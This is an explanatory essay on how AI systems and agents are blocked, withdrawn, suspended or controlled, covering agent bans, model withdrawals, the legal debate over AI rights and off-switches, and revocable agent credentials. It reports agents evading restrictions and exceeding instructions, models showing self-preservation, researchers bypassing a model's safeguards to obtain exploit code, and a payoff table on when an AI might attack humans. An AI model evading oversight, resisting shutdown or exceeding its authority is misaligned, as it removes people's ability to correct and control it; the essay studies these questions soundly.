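### How Amazon blocked Meta's agent

While its lawsuit continued, Amazon blocked another agent without going to court. In September 2026 it asked Meta to remove Amazon from the sites that Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, could use. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse. Users saw a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had accepted.

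Amazon complained that Meta's agent, Muse, didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Constantin notes that Meta had said at launch that Muse could use a person's passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

Agents already in use can therefore lose access to websites without any new statute. Chesney relied on a 1984 law and granted an injunction about four months after Amazon sued. Amazon blocked Muse using only its own terms and software. Neither restriction required a decision about legal personhood, and a company can lift its own restrictions as quickly as it imposed them.

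Amazon's technical block on Comet in August 2025 lasted less than a day, by the company's own account. A website can keep out only the agents it recognises, and platforms have the same problem with social media bots. A court order would last longer because it applies to the company that makes the agent, which can be located and has money to lose.

Neither route gives the public control over agents. Amazon decides which agents may use its store, and it has been launching its own since 2025. Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote those tools at a rival's expense (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon could block a safe agent that ignores adverts and admit a riskier one that displays them. It would have little reason to hold back its own agents if the public wanted agents to make fewer purchases. People who wanted more choice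 of agents might need competition law or a new statute to make Amazon open its store.

For now, the café owner can order the cups herself if her agent is blocked. If she and thousands of other businesses no longer had anyone who knew how to order supplies, a court would probably find it harder to grant an injunction like Chesney's. Judges must consider the public interest before issuing one, and in August the Ninth Circuit counted the loss of consumer choice against Amazon. Businesses that could not restock without their agents would have a much stronger objection.

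## Withdrawing AI systems already in use

Amazon can keep Perplexity's agent out of its store, but the agent still works on other websites. The company that runs an AI system can withdraw it everywhere at once. Several companies have withdrawn systems or features that people used every day, sometimes under government pressure and sometimes by choice. None of these cases involved legal personhood, but they provide practical evidence about permission to act and dependence.

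| System or feature | Who decided | Warning to users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom characters on Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | ByteDance and Alibaba, as new Chinese rules took effect | About ten days | Closed, though Doubao's users could move characters to another app |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | Reversed within 24 hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Permanent |
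| Erotic role-play on Replika, February 2023 | Luka, the app's maker | None | Back in March for existing users |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | None | Back after 19 days |
| Tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | None | Resumed on 1 October |

### China's rules on human-like AI

Five Chinese government agencies published rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules took effect on 15 July and prohibit content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or encourages a dependence that crowds out relationships with people. Providers must also warn against excessive use and step in when they detect addictive behaviour, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

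NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* quotes an official explanation from Wang Jiang, head of the China Cyberspace Research Institute, who wrote that long exposure to AI companions could cause addiction, draw people away from their social circles and weaken skills such as empathy. His concern about social skills resembles the worry about doctors losing practice at finding adenomas.

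In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable custom agents on their chatbots (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Alibaba closed the human-like agents on its chatbot, Qwen, on 10 July and Qwen's other agent features on 15 July. ByteDance disabled custom agents on its chatbot, Doubao, on 15 July as well. Tencent had already closed a similar feature in June.

Users had designed these agents, choosing a personality, a life story and a voice. Many made romantic partners, therapists or copies of pop stars. The companies called them agents, but people used them mainly for conversation, not to buy or book things. By May 2024, users had created more than eight million agents on Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Người dùng Trung Quốc đau buồn khi chia tay 'người tình AI'*.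 ByteDance has not published a newer count of agents.

As these reports describe them, the rules don't prohibit custom characters. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists the "healthy development" of human-like services among the rules' official aims. Doubao's notice to users attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an internet commentator who thought the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects.

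ByteDance also stayed in the companion business. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Users could move their characters to that app, Maoxiang, before Doubao deleted the data on 15 October. The closure therefore removed companions from a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom had probably never asked for one. The users most attached to a character are the most likely to follow it to another app, and they are also the people the rules are supposed to protect.

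Some users reacted as if someone had died. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend in just over a year, told reporters she cried at home every day. A woman named Chen had used recordings of a former boyfriend's voice to build a chatbot that imitated him. She joined a group that campaigned for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another imitation on a different platform, but none of the replacements felt the same. Opinion on the social network Weibo was more divided, and some users saw the closure as a sensible business decision.

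Journalists sought out upset users for these accounts, so the accounts are a poor guide to how the typical user felt. In a broader survey that the Tencent Research Institute published in April, more than 70% of young internet users said they had experienced dependence on AI at some point, and about 23% relied on it regularly or habitually. Repeating the survey would help show whether the closures reduced dependence or only moved it to other apps. In September, some users still described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

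Chen's dependence differs from the café owner's. Another agent or a human buyer could order the café's beans, but Chen wanted one particular character, so having several substitutes did not help her.

### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, with very different results. It first removed the older model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but paying customers objected so strongly that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o had a people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

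People complained for practical reasons as well as out of attachment. Some subscribers told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work, including coming up with creative ideas, to another model (OpenAI, 2026). In response, the company adjusted the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the decision.

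OpenAI justified the second removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000. The figure may also understate how much subscribers relied on the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, and did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of those customers or of all users, including those who could not choose it.

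The successful removal had several advantages over the failed one. Users had about six months to try other models, and OpenAI had changed those models to suit them. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API, which developers use to build a model into their own software, so companies whose products relied on GPT-4o could keep those products running, at least for the time being.

Users can have little control even when a transition is smooth. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 among the models the company removed from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Anyone who had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 had to switch again.

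### Replika's 2023 change

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for users worldwide. In March, after many complaints, it restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

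In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how users reacted to the update, then ran experiments to test their explanation. Users who thought their companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to consider the new version worse than the original. In further studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and would mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

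The experiments matter because users in the study of the update could not be randomly assigned to lose the feature. People who complain online about an update are also likely to be more attached than those who don't. Still, the explanation fits what happened. Users grieved over the loss of one feature, even though Replika had not deleted anyone's companion and the app's other functions still worked.

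This matters for restrictions that fall short of a ban. Forbidding one kind of conversation may upset users as much as closing the service, because they may feel that the companion has been replaced by a stranger. A regulator might not expect that. The café owner would probably not mind if her purchasing agent became less friendly, but she would mind if it could no longer pay the wholesaler, and she could work out fairly quickly what that would cost her.

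### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government was far more abrupt in withdrawing a model that people used for work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted partners could use for cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

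The order was an export control, a restriction on passing technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that every other model the company tested could reproduce the code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it says government researchers who tested its safeguards before and after the changes agreed that they were extremely strong.

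Anthropic complied but objected to the procedure. The letter had given no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wants a statute to set out a fair and transparent process. It argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

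The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and most users regained access the next day. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Some American organisations could use Mythos 5 again after the government gave approval on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners.

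When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On most paid plans, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it. This gave them fewer free days than Anthropic first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*.

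Customers who had built something around Fable 5 lost that work overnight, but few could have built much in three days. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout. The suspension is therefore good evidence that a government can withdraw a popular model within hours, but little can be inferred from it about what would happen if thousands of firms had relied on the model for years and had no alternative.

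A future order might not have to cut off everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let Americans keep their access under another such order. They would also make the order easier to issue, because a government is likely to hesitate more before shutting down a service for its own citizens.

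### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents evaded restrictions or went beyond their instructions, OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models. No government ordered it to. The pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model. Tools let a model search the web or run code, for example, so a model without them can answer a question but can do little as an agent.

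On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models, its second pause in three months, and said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It set two conditions for ending the pause: confirming that it had closed a gap in its network restrictions, and doing more red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences.

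OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It will not resume training the model involved in the incident that led to the pause.

OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when the incident occurred and the company at first stopped only one training run. The broader pause seems to have begun about five days later and lasted less than a week.

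Customers probably lost little. OpenAI said it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that the restriction on tools applied to its own staff and systems, not to the agents it sells. The people who depended on the paused models were mainly its own researchers, and the pause delayed the company's work.

The pause is more useful as evidence about who controls the agents. OpenAI could stop its most capable agents without a court order, but it also decided when they were safe enough to restart. The public learned of the restart three weeks later. A country that wanted to rely on such pauses would need a way to order one against the company's wishes, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

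### Central hosting and published weights

In each of these cases, one supplier controlled the system and ran it on computers it owned or rented. Users' messages travelled over the internet to a data centre, where the model produced replies, so the supplier could withdraw the model by no longer sending them. It didn't have to find its customers or remove anything from their computers, which is why Anthropic could cut off users around the world on a Friday evening.

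Central hosting also makes a withdrawal easy to undo. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and a supplier can keep these while the model is unavailable. Anthropic still had Fable 5's weights on 30 June, so it could restart the model the next day. A court might also order this kind of suspension. But once Doubao deleted its users' characters and conversations, a change in the rules could not bring them back unless the users had saved copies.

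Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies people have made. Alibaba, which closed the custom agents on Qwen, has published the weights of many Qwen models. Someone with a powerful enough computer can run one at home and give it whatever personality she likes. If Alibaba later took the files off its website, her copy would keep working, and she could pass it on to others.

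A government would still have some power over these models. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so most businesses rent computing power from cloud companies, and a regulator could order those companies to stop running a particular model. It could also fine firms that used the model. These measures would be hard to enforce against someone running the model on a home computer, or against a cloud company in a country that refused to cooperate.

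Withdrawing a centrally hosted model is less useful when the published alternatives are nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. The estimate is about a year old. It is also based on an index that combines many tests, so the gap could be much longer for a particular skill. If the estimate is roughly right, a government that withdrew a leading model because of its capabilities might have only a few months before anyone could download a similar one.

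Other models may already have had the ability that caused the alarm over Fable 5. Anthropic found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of other Kimi models. If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers could still find those vulnerabilities after Fable 5 was suspended, even though its users had lost access to it. Withdrawing a model makes more sense when it can do something that no published model can, as Anthropic claims is true of Mythos 5's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

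Sudden withdrawals may also encourage businesses to choose systems that a supplier cannot withdraw. A firm that lost Fable 5 without warning has a reason to run a model with published weights on its own computers, even if that model is less capable. The café owner could do the same for her purchasing agent. She would then keep the agent even if a supplier withdrew the model or a government ordered it to, but a government that later wanted to stop such agents would have to reach every owner who had done the same.

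## Whether rights for AI would forbid switching it off

In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours. Anthropic complained about the procedure, but nobody owed the model a hearing, because it had no rights. Several prominent people fear that such shutdowns would become unlawful if AI systems were legal persons. Others expect the obstacle to be political, because AI systems and their supporters might gain enough influence to block attempts to restrict the systems or repeal their legal status.

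Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would let the state switch off even an AI system with the same basic standing as a human being, provided the state stored everything needed to switch it on again. They think permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They don't think any current system deserves this standing, and they don't recommend building one that would. They call their proposal a "Plan B" in case somebody builds one anyway.

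### Warnings from Bengio, Tegmark, Harari and Suleyman

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on AI safety, told The Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He added that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* quotes his remarks.

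The physicist Max Tegmark appeared with Harari on a panel at Davos a few weeks later. Alexander and Simon cite the panel for the warning that building superintelligence once robots had rights would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done."

Harari's reply to Milei in the Financial Times focused more on power than on shutdowns. According to Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026), he wrote that personhood would give an AI system a master key to a country's financial, economic and political systems. The country might become an "AI-state", with non-human corporations governing its people as the Dutch East India Company once governed Batavia, now Jakarta.

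Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, criticises Anthropic for training its Claude models on a document that treats their consciousness as an open question. He worries that such models could start to believe they deserve rights like those of humans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). A model with that belief might resist a shutdown whatever the law said. Suleyman sees no evidence that current systems are conscious, but says that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could prevent this by design.

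### The Rights Monster

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a longer case against AI personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is the physicist who also wants global limits on AI's general capability. They examine whether an AI could qualify as a person in the way a human does, and then what would happen if it received the status of a company.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that humans have inalienable rights because each human is a lasting subject of experience who can be happy or suffer. An AI system would need the same kind of consciousness to deserve the same standing. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they think today's neural networks are unlikely to have it. Even a conscious network would probably have the wrong kind, because leading systems increasingly work as swarms, with no single lasting self to hold the rights.

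A company's legal status does not depend on consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre trace the idea to a 1250 commentary in which Pope Innocent IV treated a monastery as a fictional person that could hold rights. Because a monastery has no soul, its rights differed in kind from those of a human being. They doubt that AI systems would remain limited to the kind of rights a monastery had.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that rights exist to give their holder freedom from control, so giving them to an AI system means giving up some control over it. He expects this to begin with companies run by AI, which Delaware may allow in 2027. An agent in charge of a company could use the company's rights, including its right to spend money on elections. It could also argue its own case, which no company can do without people, and the public would sympathise with it more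 easily than with a company. Hoel predicts that some systems would use almost any right they received to press for more, until they had nearly the standing of humans without the consciousness to deserve it.

Brakel names three organisations that have promoted AI personhood for years, including the United Foundation for AI Rights. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, advocates of AI rights commonly present them as the next step in a long expansion of legal rights. American companies also gained constitutional rights gradually.

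But legal personhood does not always lead to further rights. Companies still cannot vote after centuries as legal persons, and New Zealand's Whanganui River has not acquired a right to free speech. The river is a weak guide to what an AI system would do, though, because it cannot lobby.

Delaware's draft also has a safeguard against what Hoel predicts. Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026) reports that the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. AI companies and their owners would have to win an extension, so opponents would not need to win a repeal. The companies could spend money campaigning for an extension, but they would have only three years to become rich enough to influence the outcome.

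Hoel and Aguirre call for human control over every AI system, along with registration and other safeguards. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing them rights would wrong nobody. If the design worked, it would remove the moral objection to switching them off, but it would be hard to confirm that it worked because scientists have no accepted test for consciousness.

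### Companies can be dissolved, humans cannot

Alexander and Simon agree that the two kinds of personhood raise different problems. The state creates a company and can dissolve it, so they consider the off-switch problem solved for any AI system that has only company status. This is slightly overstated, because dissolving a company does not stop its software. But an order to stop the software would not violate the software's rights, because only the company had rights.

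Natural persons are harder, because the state only recognises their personhood and cannot abolish it by withdrawing a birth certificate. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI system might deserve the same recognition if it had enough of the following:

- the ability to reason, including about right and wrong;
- autonomy, in a sense that includes taking responsibility for its actions;
- an identity that persists over time;
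- sentience or consciousness;
- a robust inclination to act morally;
- the ability to make and keep promises.

Lawmakers would decide the final list of conditions for personal rights. A system that nobody could make safe would probably not meet them, so it would have no personal rights that could prevent a shutdown. The legal problem therefore mainly concerns systems that seemed trustworthy when the state recognised them but later came under suspicion.

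### Suspension and deletion

An AI system that met the criteria for personhood would plausibly have a right to what Alexander and Simon call continuity of existence. This right resembles the human right to life and would protect the system's stored state, single identity and survival. No treaty contains it, but Alexander and Simon adopt it as a working hypothesis, arguing that it follows from the criteria for personhood, especially a lasting identity. If even this right did not prevent the state from switching the system off, lesser rights hardly would.

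Humans also have rights to life and security under international law, and states must protect them from others, which would include dangerous AI systems. When rights conflict, courts often ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder measure would achieve it. Alexander and Simon's argument depends on suspension being that milder measure.

When an AI system is suspended, its weights and state remain in storage. On many theories of identity it continues to exist, as a person does in dreamless sleep, so suspension restricts only its liberty. States routinely restrict people's liberty for public safety, for example through quarantine. A person in quarantine loses weeks of her life, whereas a suspended system doesn't age.

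| | Suspension | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and state | The state keeps them | The state destroys them |
| Right affected | Liberty | Continuity of existence |
| Nearest human comparison | Quarantine or commitment to a hospital | The death penalty |
| When it might be lawful | On evidence of risk, with a review afterwards | After a trial for very grave harm, in some countries |
| Remedy for a mistake | Restart the system | None |

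A court applying this test would have trouble approving deletion if suspension would remove the danger. Alexander and Simon therefore think the law would permit an off-switch in "almost every safety-relevant scenario" but might not permit a kill-switch. Storing suspended models seems affordable, since Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

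The state would gain some safety by deleting every copy of a system, however, because a thief or a careless employee could restart a stored one. A court would have to decide whether guards and encryption reduced that risk enough. For a system able to design a pandemic pathogen, even a small chance of theft might justify deletion.

### One suspected system

Suppose American law one day recognises the AI system that runs the café's wholesaler as a natural person. One Monday, a monitoring program finds that the system has been sending unexplained messages to the computers that control the city's water supply. Under Alexander and Simon's proposal, the case would go roughly as follows:

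1. The monitor suspends the system at once, under published rules, and preserves its weights and state. The monitor is a specialised AI without personhood. Alexander and Simon suggest Bengio's own "Scientist AI", a design meant to be intelligent without having lasting goals or much power to act.
2. A representative takes over the system's defence. The system named this person, or another AI, in advance, because it cannot follow the proceedings while it is off.
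3. A board of humans and AI persons examines the evidence. It can restart the system, keep it suspended or order retraining, much as courts order psychiatric treatment.
4. If the suspension continues, the board reviews it at fixed intervals. The government might have to show each time that no new technique could make the system safe. The representative can appeal.

American courts would probably judge this procedure by *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man who lost his disability benefits. The court held that the government could stop the payments first and give him a full hearing later. It weighed the individual's interest against the government's, and considered the risk of a mistaken decision and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk.

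The wholesaler's system would be inactive for a few days, while the government would be protecting a city's drinking water, so both considerations favour suspending first. The risk of a mistake is more difficult, because even an accurate monitor would suspend many harmless systems if dangerous ones were rare.

Suppose there are 10,000 AI persons and 10 are dangerous. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100. Of the roughly 109 systems it suspends, only 9 are dangerous, or about 8%. If the state deleted every flagged system instead, it would destroy about 100 innocent persons, who would lose only a few days if suspended.

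An 8% chance of danger may justify a short pause, but not a long one under the rules for humans. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state may commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. If the board applied that standard and found nothing beyond the monitor's warning, it would have to restart the wholesaler's system.

Rights would then still allow a system to be switched off, but could require the state to switch it back on. Today a company or regulator can leave a model it finds suspicious off forever without proving anything to the model. Alexander and Simon accept that some risk would remain after a system was switched back on, but they think the arrangement could still be safer overall because a system that expects a fair hearing has less reason to fight the suspension.

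If the board found convincing evidence that the system had already done serious harm, a criminal trial would follow, with a higher burden of proof. Places that have the death penalty might allow deletion as a sentence. Most European countries have abolished the death penalty by treaty, so they might have to keep even a guilty system in storage.

### Speed and the number of copies

No court could have held a hearing before the wholesaler's messages reached the water company. Judge Chesney took about four months to grant Amazon's injunction against Perplexity, in a case about a shopping agent. Alexander and Simon avoid this delay by putting the hearing after the suspension, so a slow court would mainly affect the suspended system.

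The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect, and a judge might just as quickly order a dangerous system restarted while its appeal was pending. A statute could keep suspended systems off until the board had decided, though the systems' lawyers would probably challenge it.

The monitor itself might cause legal trouble. Brandon Garrett, a professor at Duke University, argues that a government cannot protect people's due process rights if it relies on a "black box", an AI system whose reasons nobody can inspect (Duke Law, 2026). He was writing about human defendants and claimants, but a representative for the wholesaler's system would have the same complaint, because she could not contest the warning without knowing which messages had caused it.

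The number of copies would put a greater strain on hearings. If the faulty system had 5,000 copies and each were entitled to a two-hour hearing, the hearings would take 10,000 hours. A board that sat 30 hours a week for 48 weeks a year would need almost seven years. A hundred boards could finish in under four weeks, but they would have to repeat the work at every review.

People would be safe in the meantime because the copies would remain off. The burden of waiting would fall on the copies, and Alexander and Simon acknowledge that suspending them forever would amount to deleting them.

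One hearing might settle most of the cases. If the danger came from the weights that all 5,000 copies share, the evidence would be the same for each. A copy would need a separate hearing only if it had become dangerous through something it learned or did on its own.

It is also doubtful that every copy would count as a person. Alexander and Simon think that current language models lack the lasting identity needed for legal responsibility, because one model runs as a vast number of short-lived instances. They see a better candidate in a robot that does all its thinking on its own hardware and cannot be backed up. Limiting personhood to such robots would reduce the number of hearings, but the state would then be storing the only copy of each suspended robot, and a warehouse fire could destroy it permanently.

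### Whether the legal answer meets the political fear

Alexander and Simon show how judges might apply existing law to a dangerous system. Hoel and Aguirre fear that AI persons would get the law changed. If AI persons could vote and outnumbered humans, they could elect a legislature that abolished the monitor and the board, even if court precedents on quarantine supported keeping them.

That outcome would require voting rights, which natural persons do not automatically have. Children, for example, have a right to life but cannot vote. A legislature could give AI systems a right to a hearing before deletion and little else. This would fit the view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and recombine.

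Even a small bundle of rights could have political drawbacks. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who is writing a book in defence of AI rights, concedes more than Alexander and Simon do. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he expects partial legal protections would still "hobble" efforts to shut down, test, confine or modify AI systems. Large numbers of these systems could also sway elections and accumulate wealth.

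Companies might also use these rights. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) think robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which they say have weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. They fear that robot rights would protect AI companies from accountability. For example, a company whose profitable system was under suspicion could pay lawyers to defend the system's right to exist and delay an investigation of the company's conduct.

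Repeal is the larger difficulty. If Congress recognised AI systems as natural persons and later regretted it, it could not withdraw that status under Alexander and Simon's theory, because recognition only acknowledges a fact. Congress could argue that the systems had never met the criteria, but judges would have to settle that without an accepted test for consciousness. The government could still control what each system may do, and suspend dangerous ones individually, but it would have lost the power to reverse the legal status of AI systems, which is a large part of what Hoel and Aguirre fear.

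### Property rights and the value of a promise

Some researchers think certain rights would make AI systems less dangerous. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, assumes that AI with human-level abilities will, by default, pursue goals that people don't want. It argues that this puts humans and AI into strategic competition that could end in catastrophic violence.

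Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare (AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025). Suppose a coffee wholesaler's AI system could own money. It would deliver beans to a café because it could keep the payment, and it could extend credit because it could sue if the owner didn't pay. Each trade would give both sides something to lose. Salib and Goldstein compare this with trade between countries, which tends to promote peace because countries gain far more from trade than from war.

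The system's incentive to trade rather than attack depends on whether it expects to keep these rights. Suppose that it earns $10 million a year from trade, and that attacking its human customers would gain it $60 million on average, allowing for the chance of failure. At the end of each year, there is some chance that the legislature will repeal its rights, after which it earns nothing.

| Chance of repeal each year | Expected years of trade | Expected income | More profitable choice |
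|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $200 million | Trade |
| 10% | 10 | $100 million | Trade |
| 25% | 4 | $40 million | Attack |

In this example, the system does better by attacking once the yearly chance of repeal exceeds about 17%. A legislature that kept the power to repeal the rights at will, and often threatened to use it, could therefore weaken the cooperation the rights were meant to produce.

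Alexander and Simon see the same limitation. They think rights the state can dissolve may be enough for business deals, but that a system whose existence is at stake may cooperate only with a guarantee the state cannot revoke. A promise that every suspension will be reversible and subject to review would give the system less to lose by accepting a suspension than by resisting it. They leave the full argument to a companion paper.

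All of this assumes the system wants something people can offer. If it needed no customers, or could seize everything with little risk, property and a fair hearing would give it little reason to cooperate.

The tension is weaker when the law allows repeal only for a stated cause. If the wholesaler's system can lose its rights only by attacking people, it can keep them by behaving well, so the threat of revocation gives it a reason to cooperate.

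Compensation could also help if a legislature wanted to end the rights of systems that had done nothing wrong. At a 25% yearly chance of repeal, a guaranteed payment of $25 million would raise the system's expected income from trade from $40 million to $65 million, which would again make trade more profitable than attack. The system would have to believe the promise, which would be easier if the constitutional duty to pay for property the state takes also covered AI systems. The public would have to fund the compensation, as Indian taxpayers funded the dividend that Parliament guaranteed to the East India Company's shareholders.

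## Designing agents so that their authority can be withdrawn

After the Dartmouth College case, American states reserved the power to change the companies they created. Developers and regulators of AI agents can reserve a similar power in software by making an agent's authority expire unless someone renews it.

Most agents now usually keep their authority until someone withdraws it. The café owner gives her purchasing agent access to an account and a payment card once, and the agent can order beans until she cancels the access or the card expires, even if she forgets about it. Several recent designs would change this default. They mainly concern permission to act, though two also involve legal personhood.

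### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, set out the most detailed of these designs in November, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to log in. The protocols cannot show which person or company answers for the agent, or whether that person's authority is still valid. Under AULA, the café's purchasing agent would work as follows:

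1. The owner registers the agent before it does anything. The public entry contains no names, but the registrar knows who is responsible. The registry refuses any agent whose ownership is unclear, including one set up to act on its own behalf.
2. She signs a mandate, partly in ordinary language and partly in code. It might let the agent spend up to $500 a week with approved wholesalers.
3. Before each order, a separate program called a legal interlock tests the order against the mandate. It can allow the order, block it, refer it to the owner or ask another service for up-to-date information.
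4. The agent carries a signed digital credential that encodes its limits and expires on a set date. If it passes work to a second agent, that agent's credential can have the same limits or narrower ones.
5. The wholesaler's own interlock checks the credential against the registry's record before accepting the order. It can use a saved copy of the record, so it doesn't need a live connection.
6. A "call-home" clause makes the agent contact its control plane, the service that holds its current legal status, at set intervals. If the agent stays out of contact for longer than the clause allows, it loses its authority.
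7. When the owner withdraws the agent's authority, the control plane tells the agent's interlock and cancels every credential derived from the agent's own. The cancellation also goes to the interlocks of trading partners, and the registry records it afterwards.

The agent may still be running after the last step. It can write an order for beans, but the wholesaler's software will refuse it. This "legal kill switch" therefore works without the agent's cooperation, but only if the wholesaler, the bank and everyone else the agent deals with all use the system.

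A trading partner that has not heard about the withdrawal can keep accepting the credential until it expires, so the expiry date limits the damage. If the café owner's weekly order is $500, a credential with one day left allows at most one more order, while one with 30 days left could cost her more than $2,000. Credentials that expire sooner reduce that risk, but they need more renewals, and each renewal can fail.

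The delay matters because contract law protects people who rely on an agent's apparent authority. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, a man remained liable to a trader who didn't know that his insanity had ended his agent's authority. The café owner could similarly owe the wholesaler for beans her agent ordered after she dismissed it. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the two businesses agree in advance that a recorded withdrawal counts as notice. A legislature would have to decide whether an entry in the registry also counts as notice to a seller who has no contract with her.

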